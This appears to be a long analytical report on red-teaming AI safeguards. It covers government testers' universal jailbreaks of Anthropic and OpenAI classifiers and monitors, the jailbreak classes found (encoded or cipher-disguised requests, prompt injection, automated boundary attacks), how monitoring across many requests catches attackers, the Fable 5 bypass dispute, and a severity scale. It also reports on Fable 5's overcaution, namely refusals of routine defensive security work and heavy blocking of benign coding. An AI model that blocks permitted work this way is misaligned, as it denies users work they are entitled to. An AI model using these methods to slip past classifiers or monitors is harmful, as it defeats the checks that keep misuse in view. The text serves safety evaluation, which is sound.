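According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access and let testers read its monitor's written reasoning, so they could see why the monitor had let a harmful answer through. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts so that testers could keep working after setting off alarms.

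Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government testers during critical phases. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special configurations in response to its results. Repeated rounds let testers learn the system well enough to find complicated weaknesses, and let them check the fixes for the weaknesses they found.

Outsiders without this access might take much longer to find the jailbreaks that government testers find, or might never find them. A failed search by these testers would reassure a developer, but by December 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

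### Finding the layer that failed

OpenAI also let UK AISI switch off individual safeguards, which helps testers find patterns in what each one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has three layers and each independently misses one in ten of a tester's attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 then gets past all three, so a tester who makes 500 attempts will probably have no successes. With two layers off, the same 500 attempts produce about 50 misses by the remaining layer, enough for the tester to look for what those misses have in common.

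Those 50 misses are not 50 failures of the system, because the other layers would have caught most of them. When an attack on the complete system succeeds, inside access helps testers find out why. In a system with two tiers, like OpenAI's monitor, the possible causes include these:

| What testers observe | Where the fault lies | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The topic classifier does not flag the exchange | First tier | New training examples |
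| The monitor reads the exchange but misjudges it | Second tier, or the policy it applies | More training or clearer rules |
| The monitor flags the answer, but the user still receives it | The software that enforces the decision | An engineering fix |
| The content never reaches a classifier | The configuration of the product | Sending the content through the classifiers |

A user would see a forbidden answer in all four cases. A developer who knew only that might retrain a classifier that was working properly.

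UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering changes to the product, corrections to how the system enforced its policy, and extra training for the classifiers. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Anthropic's first bounty had exposed a related fault in the serving software.

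### Findings and repairs

The two companies described the findings by general class. Anthropic did not say which institute made which discovery.

| System | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early classifiers | Prompt injection that got past detection | Patches |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | A redesign of the safeguards |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Requests disguised by ciphers and similar means | Better detection of disguised content |
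| Anthropic's classifiers | Universal jailbreaks disguised to suit Anthropic's particular defences | Targeted changes to the filters |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that an automated system developed from a weaker one | Still in progress in September 2025 |
| OpenAI's monitors | Universal jailbreaks, found by hand and by automated attacks | Improvements measured against the same set of jailbreaks |
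| OpenAI's products | Content that bypassed moderation | Changes to the configuration |
| ChatGPT agent | Two security flaws | Fixes within one business day |

The second finding in the table had the largest consequences. Anthropic chose to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to deal with the whole class of jailbreaks. Training the classifiers to recognise only that one would have left the same weakness open to others like it. Anthropic did not name the new design, but the description fits the exchange classifier.

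A redesign takes more work than a patch, so a developer can't do one for every report. It is worthwhile when more training examples would not help, as with the earlier classifier that saw only the answer.

Anthropic gave the institutes continuing access to newer classifiers, which was a form of retesting, but its account includes no retest figures for any of its repairs. Readers therefore can't tell how the repaired versions did. Anthropic wrote that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", which is a much stronger claim than a finite set of tests could support.

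There is slightly more evidence about OpenAI's repairs, because UK AISI attacked the system again after each round of changes. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and testers set off many alarms while developing it. This result is useful because the testers knew the earlier weaknesses, but neither side published the number of attempts or alarms.

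The two flaws in ChatGPT agent endangered the agent's own user, whereas the classifiers are meant to stop a user from misusing the model. CAISI, which later tested Claude Fable 5 as well, found that the flaws could in some circumstances let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. Its testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that an attacker could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time.

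Separate teams could easily have missed this, because a software specialist might have dismissed the flaws as unexploitable and a language model specialist might never have looked for them. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and used ChatGPT agent itself to help with the search.

### Continuing jailbreaks in cybersecurity

UK AISI's later work with OpenAI was less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which the institute could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours. Some worked throughout long autonomous tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

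OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before release. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, which suggests that the fixes addressed individual attacks more than the pattern behind them.

OpenAI's automated search produced a jailbreak that let the model solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of computer security problems, with the safeguards running. When OpenAI retested the same jailbreak after repairs, the model solved none, which shows only that OpenAI had blocked that attack. The part of the later GPT-6 Astra card on jailbreak testing reports no new round by either government institute.

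Cyber misuse may be harder to block than misuse for biological weapons. UK AISI points out that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block, and security engineers routinely need to find and test weaknesses in software. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have caught and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The two sets contained different material, so only part of the gap may be due to the subject.

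### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

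UK AISI did not name the systems, so the figures don't show whether one developer had improved its own product or a different developer had better safeguards. Other comparisons show how much the time depends on what the testers attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of UK AISI's red team, gave approximate times for some of these comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
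|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, biological requests | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological requests | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The last row shows a roughly 30-fold difference between subjects within a single model, nearly as large as the improvement between the two systems. Developers had concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology, so someone who measured another subject might have seen almost no progress.

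Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric", for good reason. The testers got the 10-minute result by finding and applying a public attack they already knew, but they had to invent a new attack for the second system, so the two times measure different kinds of work. If somebody had published a working jailbreak for the second system the next day, its time would also have fallen to minutes without any change in its safeguards.

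Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If each figure comes from a single search and successes arrive randomly at a steady rate, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could be far from 40. Several testers working separately on each system would give a much better estimate.

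The testers also had more experience and probably better tools when they attacked the later system, so the comparison may understate how much the defences had improved. Attack time depends on skill, so seven hours of a specialist's time does not convert directly into a figure for a novice. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

The measure also counts only whether the model complied. UK AISI warns that this may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Elsewhere the institute reports that its universal jailbreaks yield forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar unguarded model. This is more worrying than Anthropic's 2025 result, in which some jailbreaks badly damaged the model's answers.

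Even so, the longer times are probably a real improvement. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers. In data from a public contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A more capable model will not necessarily be safer if its developer invests less in protecting it.

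UK AISI also argues that imperfect safeguards can be worth having because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability usually falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually become available in models with weaker protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can give governments and others time to prepare. On this view, making jailbreaks slow and difficult for long enough is a more realistic goal than making them impossible.

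### What hours of testing can prove

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks of classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on one of these defences and found only one fully successful attack.

This result weakens any assurance based mainly on hours of testing. Anthropic had reported 3,700 hours for its public challenge, and OpenAI cited more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. Such totals can help estimate how often similar testers using similar methods would succeed. If successes came at random, one success in 3,700 hours would be compatible with a true rate as high as one every 660 hours or so. But that estimate holds only if the next attacker works in the same way as the previous ones, and the earlier hours are very little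 help in predicting how long a new method will take.

Automation also makes it harder to define how many human hours a jailbreak takes. UK AISI spent months on research before its method worked, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. A team does most of this work only once, so the human hours per jailbreak would be high for the first success and much lower for later ones.

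The classifiers may still be useful despite this result. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer attempts, who would struggle to build such a method. The institute also tested OpenAI's classifier with accounts that were exempt from bans. It told both companies before publication, withheld some details, and released no code or working attacks. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures.

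Testing hours are still worth reporting, but readers also need to know who the testers were, what access and tools they had, and how many attempts they made. The number of alarms they set off may be more informative than any of these, because it indicates whether the developer could have stopped them before they finished.

### Monitoring across many requests

UK AISI recommends that developers monitor patterns across many requests as well as checking each one separately. It argues that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because an attacker who can keep trying will keep learning from the results. A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time doesn't take earlier suspicious attempts into account.

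Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its redesigned system. A typical user would set off one flag in 2,000 requests, while someone developing a jailbreak might set off hundreds. The difference would be obvious even if the classifier had misjudged many of the individual requests, so a monitoring system could detect the unusual activity without recognising the attack itself.

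Scientists with legitimate requests make it harder to identify attackers by counting flags. A chemist who sent 2,000 requests would get 68 flags if the classifier flagged 3.4% of them, roughly the added refusal rate for chemistry conversations under Anthropic's earlier classifiers. A limit of ten flags would catch the chemist along with the attacker, so the developer would need a higher limit, or reviewers who look at what the flagged requests have in common. Counting by account is also inadequate when one person has several accounts, which is why UK AISI refers to patterns across traffic.

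OpenAI has moved in this direction. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations.

There is little direct evidence, however, that monitoring would stop a skilled attacker in time. OpenAI and UK AISI inferred that it would because testers set off many alarms during the 2025 work. But the testers had no reason to be careful because they knew nobody would ban them, so a real attacker might set off fewer. A better test would put some of the same experts on ordinary accounts with enforcement switched on and record how far they got before the developer noticed.

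## The Claude Fable 5 bypass report and the new classifier, June to July 2026

Requests about computer security are hard to sort into harmless and dangerous, and a dispute over one such case led to the withdrawal of a leading model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way past the model's safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

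### Testing before the release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

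Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, which is weak evidence that none could be found. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge found one in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate a 1,000-hour search would find none about 76% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during its own brief period of testing.

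Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Fixed attacks like these almost never worked in Franco's study either, although adaptive ones sometimes did. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could backtrack or restart when the classifiers blocked it. The company said it had seen no successful jailbreak on complex, realistic tasks, which leaves open how often the attacker succeeded on the simple tasks that made up most of that test.

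### What the Amazon researchers found

Little of the Amazon report is public. The fullest outside description is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion.

The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it helped with ordinary defensive work on the same code and identified vulnerabilities in the process. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

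In one case the model also wrote a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how someone could exploit a vulnerability. Security teams often use such code to understand a flaw and check that they have fixed it, but an attacker could use it as a starting point. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on the model's ability to write this kind of code, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

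### The order and the suspension

Amazon took its findings to senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model but no details of the threat.

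The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including many Anthropic employees, from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

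The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model because he considered the jailbreak minor.

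### Four categories of cyber use

Whether the finding was minor depends on what the classifiers are supposed to stop. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the classifiers to distinguish. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
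|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Examining publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
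| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses, but Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals carry out high-risk activities as part of their daily work, and whether these activities are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation usually can't verify either.

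The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is even harder to apply because it depends on what other models can do. A request could move from one category to the other when a competitor releases a better model. A classifier also has to categorize a request before anyone knows how difficult the vulnerability is to find, or whether the code contains one.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 25 points.

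| Request | Normal score | Score with jailbreak | Result if the system blocks above 50 | Result if the system blocks above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 90 | 65 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 35 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Probably harmless | 45 | 20 | Allowed | Allowed |

With the lower threshold, the jailbreak gets an answer only to the probably harmless request, which the system with the higher threshold would have allowed anyway. But honest users who send such a request without a jailbreak get no answer from Fable 5.

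A wide margin is useful against jailbreaks that make a request look somewhat safer, but much less useful against those that prevent the classifier from recognising the subject. If a jailbreak disguised a clearly harmful request so well that it scored 10, neither threshold would stop it.

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds:

| Kind of jailbreak | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
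| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, which are mostly low-risk or benign, and sometimes ambiguous ones |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behaviour from the categories that the classifiers are meant to block |
| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviours |

Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor group. Most of the Amazon findings fit that group, since Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk dual use. The exploit demonstration fits less easily, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The company can still call the bypass minor because its definition of a minor jailbreak includes some ambiguous behaviour, and because a test that confirms a repair may have to trigger the original flaw. But this case was closer to the boundary than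 the company's phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity work" suggests.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence came from testing other models on the same tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

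This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anyone who wanted them could have got them from a weaker model, and at least one of those models, Kimi K2.7, was outside the reach of US export controls. Anthropic ran the test itself, but dozens of security specialists also wrote in an open letter that people could reproduce the findings with GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Most of the specialists had not read the Amazon report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate test would be.

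The comparison is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a test that eight models of very different ability all pass is too easy to show what the best of them can do. The Amazon researchers had used known and planted vulnerabilities, and Anthropic described those it had reviewed on 12 June as relatively simple. Fable 5 would look no more dangerous than Haiku 4.5 on such vulnerabilities, even if the bypass had unlocked everything Fable 5 could do.

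A more informative test would use difficult vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 with the bypass found almost none of them, the safeguards would still be protecting the abilities that matter, and the bypass would be minor in the sense Anthropic intends. If it found most of them, the bypass would be a serious failure of the safeguards that the researchers happened to demonstrate on easy examples. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its supporting results cover only the tasks in the Amazon report.

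The government published no evidence that the technique worked on harder tasks either. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's view but does not settle the matter.

### The government's case

Officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards than about what the researchers had extracted. One told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that a weaker model could have written the same code. The argument has some force because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, safety depends entirely on the safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability. Any gap is then a reason to look for more.

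Anthropic helped this argument by saying at launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The open letter disagreed, saying that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". If the specialists were right, the safeguards and the order both had less to protect than Anthropic had claimed.

The order contained little technical reasoning. In his letter, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),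 which cites the same letter. Lutnick did not explain why the bypass made this more likely.

Nolan also cites an unconfirmed report by the news outlet Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review had been required, according to S&P Global (2026).

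A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different kind of reason for the order: Anthropic had been overconfident. The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This criticism of Anthropic's response could be fair even if the company was right about the severity of the bypass.

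### The new classifier

Anthropic still argued that the bypass was minor, but it worked with the government to train an improved classifier to detect and block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too general to help an attacker.

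Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeats the Amazon researchers' work may therefore get much the same answers as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier is useful mainly for harder tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which belong to the company's benign category. It gave no figure for the increase. Even a small increase can be disruptive, because a coding task may involve many requests. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of a false positive, a task with 100 requests has about a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

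Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. She reasoned that a model has to recognise a flaw to repair it, so a classifier cannot remove one ability and leave the other. The 99% figure is evidence against her claim that the behaviour could not be fixed, at least for the technique in the report, but the extra false positives support her claim that trying would make the model worse for defence. In July she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and called for broad access for defenders as soon as possible.

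Fable 5 was already unusually restrictive before the change. The open letter's signatories recalled that its refusals of basic defensive tasks became a joke among security workers on launch day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The wide margin also kept several independent organisations from testing the model fully, because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and the fallback rate was 100% on the programming benchmark ProgramBench, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

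### Known techniques and their variants

The 99% figure covers only the technique that the classifier was built to block. Like a retest on old prompts, it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks a changed version of that technique. That rate could be very different, because a classifier may learn features of its training examples that have little to do with the danger, such as their wording or the order of the user's requests.

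Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts that use a known technique but only 60% of attempts that use a variant of it. In a test of 950 known attempts and 50 variants, it would block about 97% overall, but an attacker who used only the variant would succeed 40% of the time.

There is some reason to think Anthropic's classifier does better than this. The company says it targeted the behaviour, which is broader than any one set of requests that leads to it. False positives also rose, and a classifier that had only memorised the Amazon prompts would rarely interfere with other people's debugging. The rise shows that the classifier generalises beyond those prompts, but it could still miss variants of them while blocking too much harmless work.

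Anthropic reported how its revised 2025 classifiers performed on attack techniques held out of the training data. It did not publish such results for the new classifier, or the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had just blocked in GPT-5.6, which suggests that variants of blocked attacks matter in practice.

### CAISI's assessment

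CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic, whose product was being tested, reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also gives Anthropic as the source of this assessment. Anthropic did not say how long CAISI had tested the safeguards, which attacks it had tried or how the two versions compared.

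The praise also covered the original safeguards, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model because of a gap in them. The two positions are compatible, since safeguards can resist nearly every attack and still have one gap, but they suggest that the department's testers and leadership applied different standards.

The department's decisions provide some independent support. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. These decisions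 show that the government was satisfied enough to lift the order, which is a lower standard than "extraordinarily strong".

### Public jailbreak claims after the launch

Others besides Amazon's researchers reported getting past the safeguards. Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained restricted information from Fable 5 on several subjects, and posted screenshots. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's claims and those of a second, unnamed researcher had alarmed the administration.

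Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that the method had only persuaded the model to continue after it had refused in conversation. The classifiers operate separately, so overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

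The distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound, and a screenshot of a model discussing a forbidden subject does not show that an attacker gained anything. But Anthropic was evaluating its own system, and outsiders could not easily check its conclusions. The fallback makes public claims harder to assess, because an answer in a Fable 5 session may have come from Opus 4.8.

### The demand to block every jailbreak

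On 18 June, officials told reporters that Anthropic had to fix the problem if it wanted to release Fable 5 again, and should stop arguing that the risk was exaggerated, according to 张's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese news article that relays other press reports. The article adds that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that users could bypass the safeguards protecting Mythos's sensitive abilities.

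The article describes the government's goal as "zero jailbreaks", but the demands it lists are narrower. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the known problem, test all its leading models continuously, and report any jailbreaks it found. The NSA and CAISI had said they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model, so the company would have to do that work.

If the government did mean that no jailbreak could remain, there is strong evidence that the demand can't be met. By December 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and narrow ones are easier to find. The independent experts 张 cited increasingly thought that complete prevention was impossible and that skilled users or future models would eventually get around any safeguard. Anthropic argued that making every developer withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all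 new model deployments".

Other critics focused on the harm to defenders and on how the government had made its decision. The open letter organised by Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, had more than 40 signatories by 14 June. They argued the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepted that some models might need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions required a transparent process with clear rules. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

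Despite these arguments, developers can't ignore narrow jailbreaks. The practical alternative to blocking everything is to judge how serious each finding is and fix the worst ones quickly. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also relies on monitoring to catch attacks that get through. For Fable 5, it began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

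The government's terms for lifting the controls were closer to this approach than to requiring zero jailbreaks. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to share its fixes after a significant jailbreak so the testers can test them independently.

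### Safeguard changes later in 2026

Anthropic said in June that it would narrow its overly broad safeguards as soon as it could. It did so for biology in August, with the retrained classifier that sent far fewer questions to the weaker model. Anthropic still held that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the change was an attempt to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones more accurately.

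When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release", but it became more cautious with newer models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

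## Rating and reporting jailbreaks

A developer with a bug bounty, outside testers and its own automated attackers can get more jailbreak reports than it can handle at once. Fixes take staff time, and a stricter classifier usually also blocks more harmless requests. The developer therefore has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and whether some are too minor to fix.

The order in which a developer repairs jailbreaks can greatly affect the total harm they cause. Suppose ten reports are waiting and the developer can repair one jailbreak a week. Nine of the jailbreaks each cause one unit of harm a week until repaired, and the tenth causes 16. The total harm is 70 units if the developer repairs the serious one first, about 138 on average if the order is random, and 205 if the serious one is last.

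It is hard to recognise which jailbreaks are serious. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and they had no common scale for describing it. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among Anthropic's partners in the work. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

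### The four axes of Anthropic's scale

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing that other tools don't already offer |
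| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

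Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes days of expert prompting but then speeds up professional hackers would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

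The developer adds the four scores and converts the total to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Among Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

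Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a constant. If that constant is three, scores of 2 and 1 multiply the risk by 9 and 3, which together is 27, the same as for a total of 3 points. But a score of 0 then multiplies the risk by one instead of reducing it to zero, so a public, easy jailbreak that worked on every task could reach a high total even if attackers learned nothing new from it.

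Anthropic avoids this with a rule for capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A zero on any other axis does not end the scoring, so a jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability and that nobody else knows about can still be serious if the vulnerability is important enough.

Jailbreaks with the same total can also differ in ways that affect which one a developer should fix first. A powerful jailbreak known to one trustworthy researcher may get the same total as a weak one that anybody can copy from a website. The secret one could quickly become much more dangerous if it leaked, while the public one is already about as easy to find as it can be. The developer therefore needs the four separate scores as well as the level.

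### Raising a score but not lowering it

The provisional level is a minimum. The developer can raise it if the calculation seems to understate the risk, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for raising a level:

- The model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.
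- The developer has no quick repair, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with another weakness that the developer has yet to fix.

The rule should make it harder for a company to downgrade an embarrassing report after the calculation. But it is a weaker protection than it looks, because the company also chooses the four scores used in the calculation. A company that wanted a lower level could judge the capability gain to be smaller, and a capability gain of zero would decide the level on its own.

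The Fable 5 bypass would rate CJS-0 on the tasks in the Amazon report, because weaker models could do those tasks too. It might rate far higher on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find, so the rating depends on which tasks the grader tests.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

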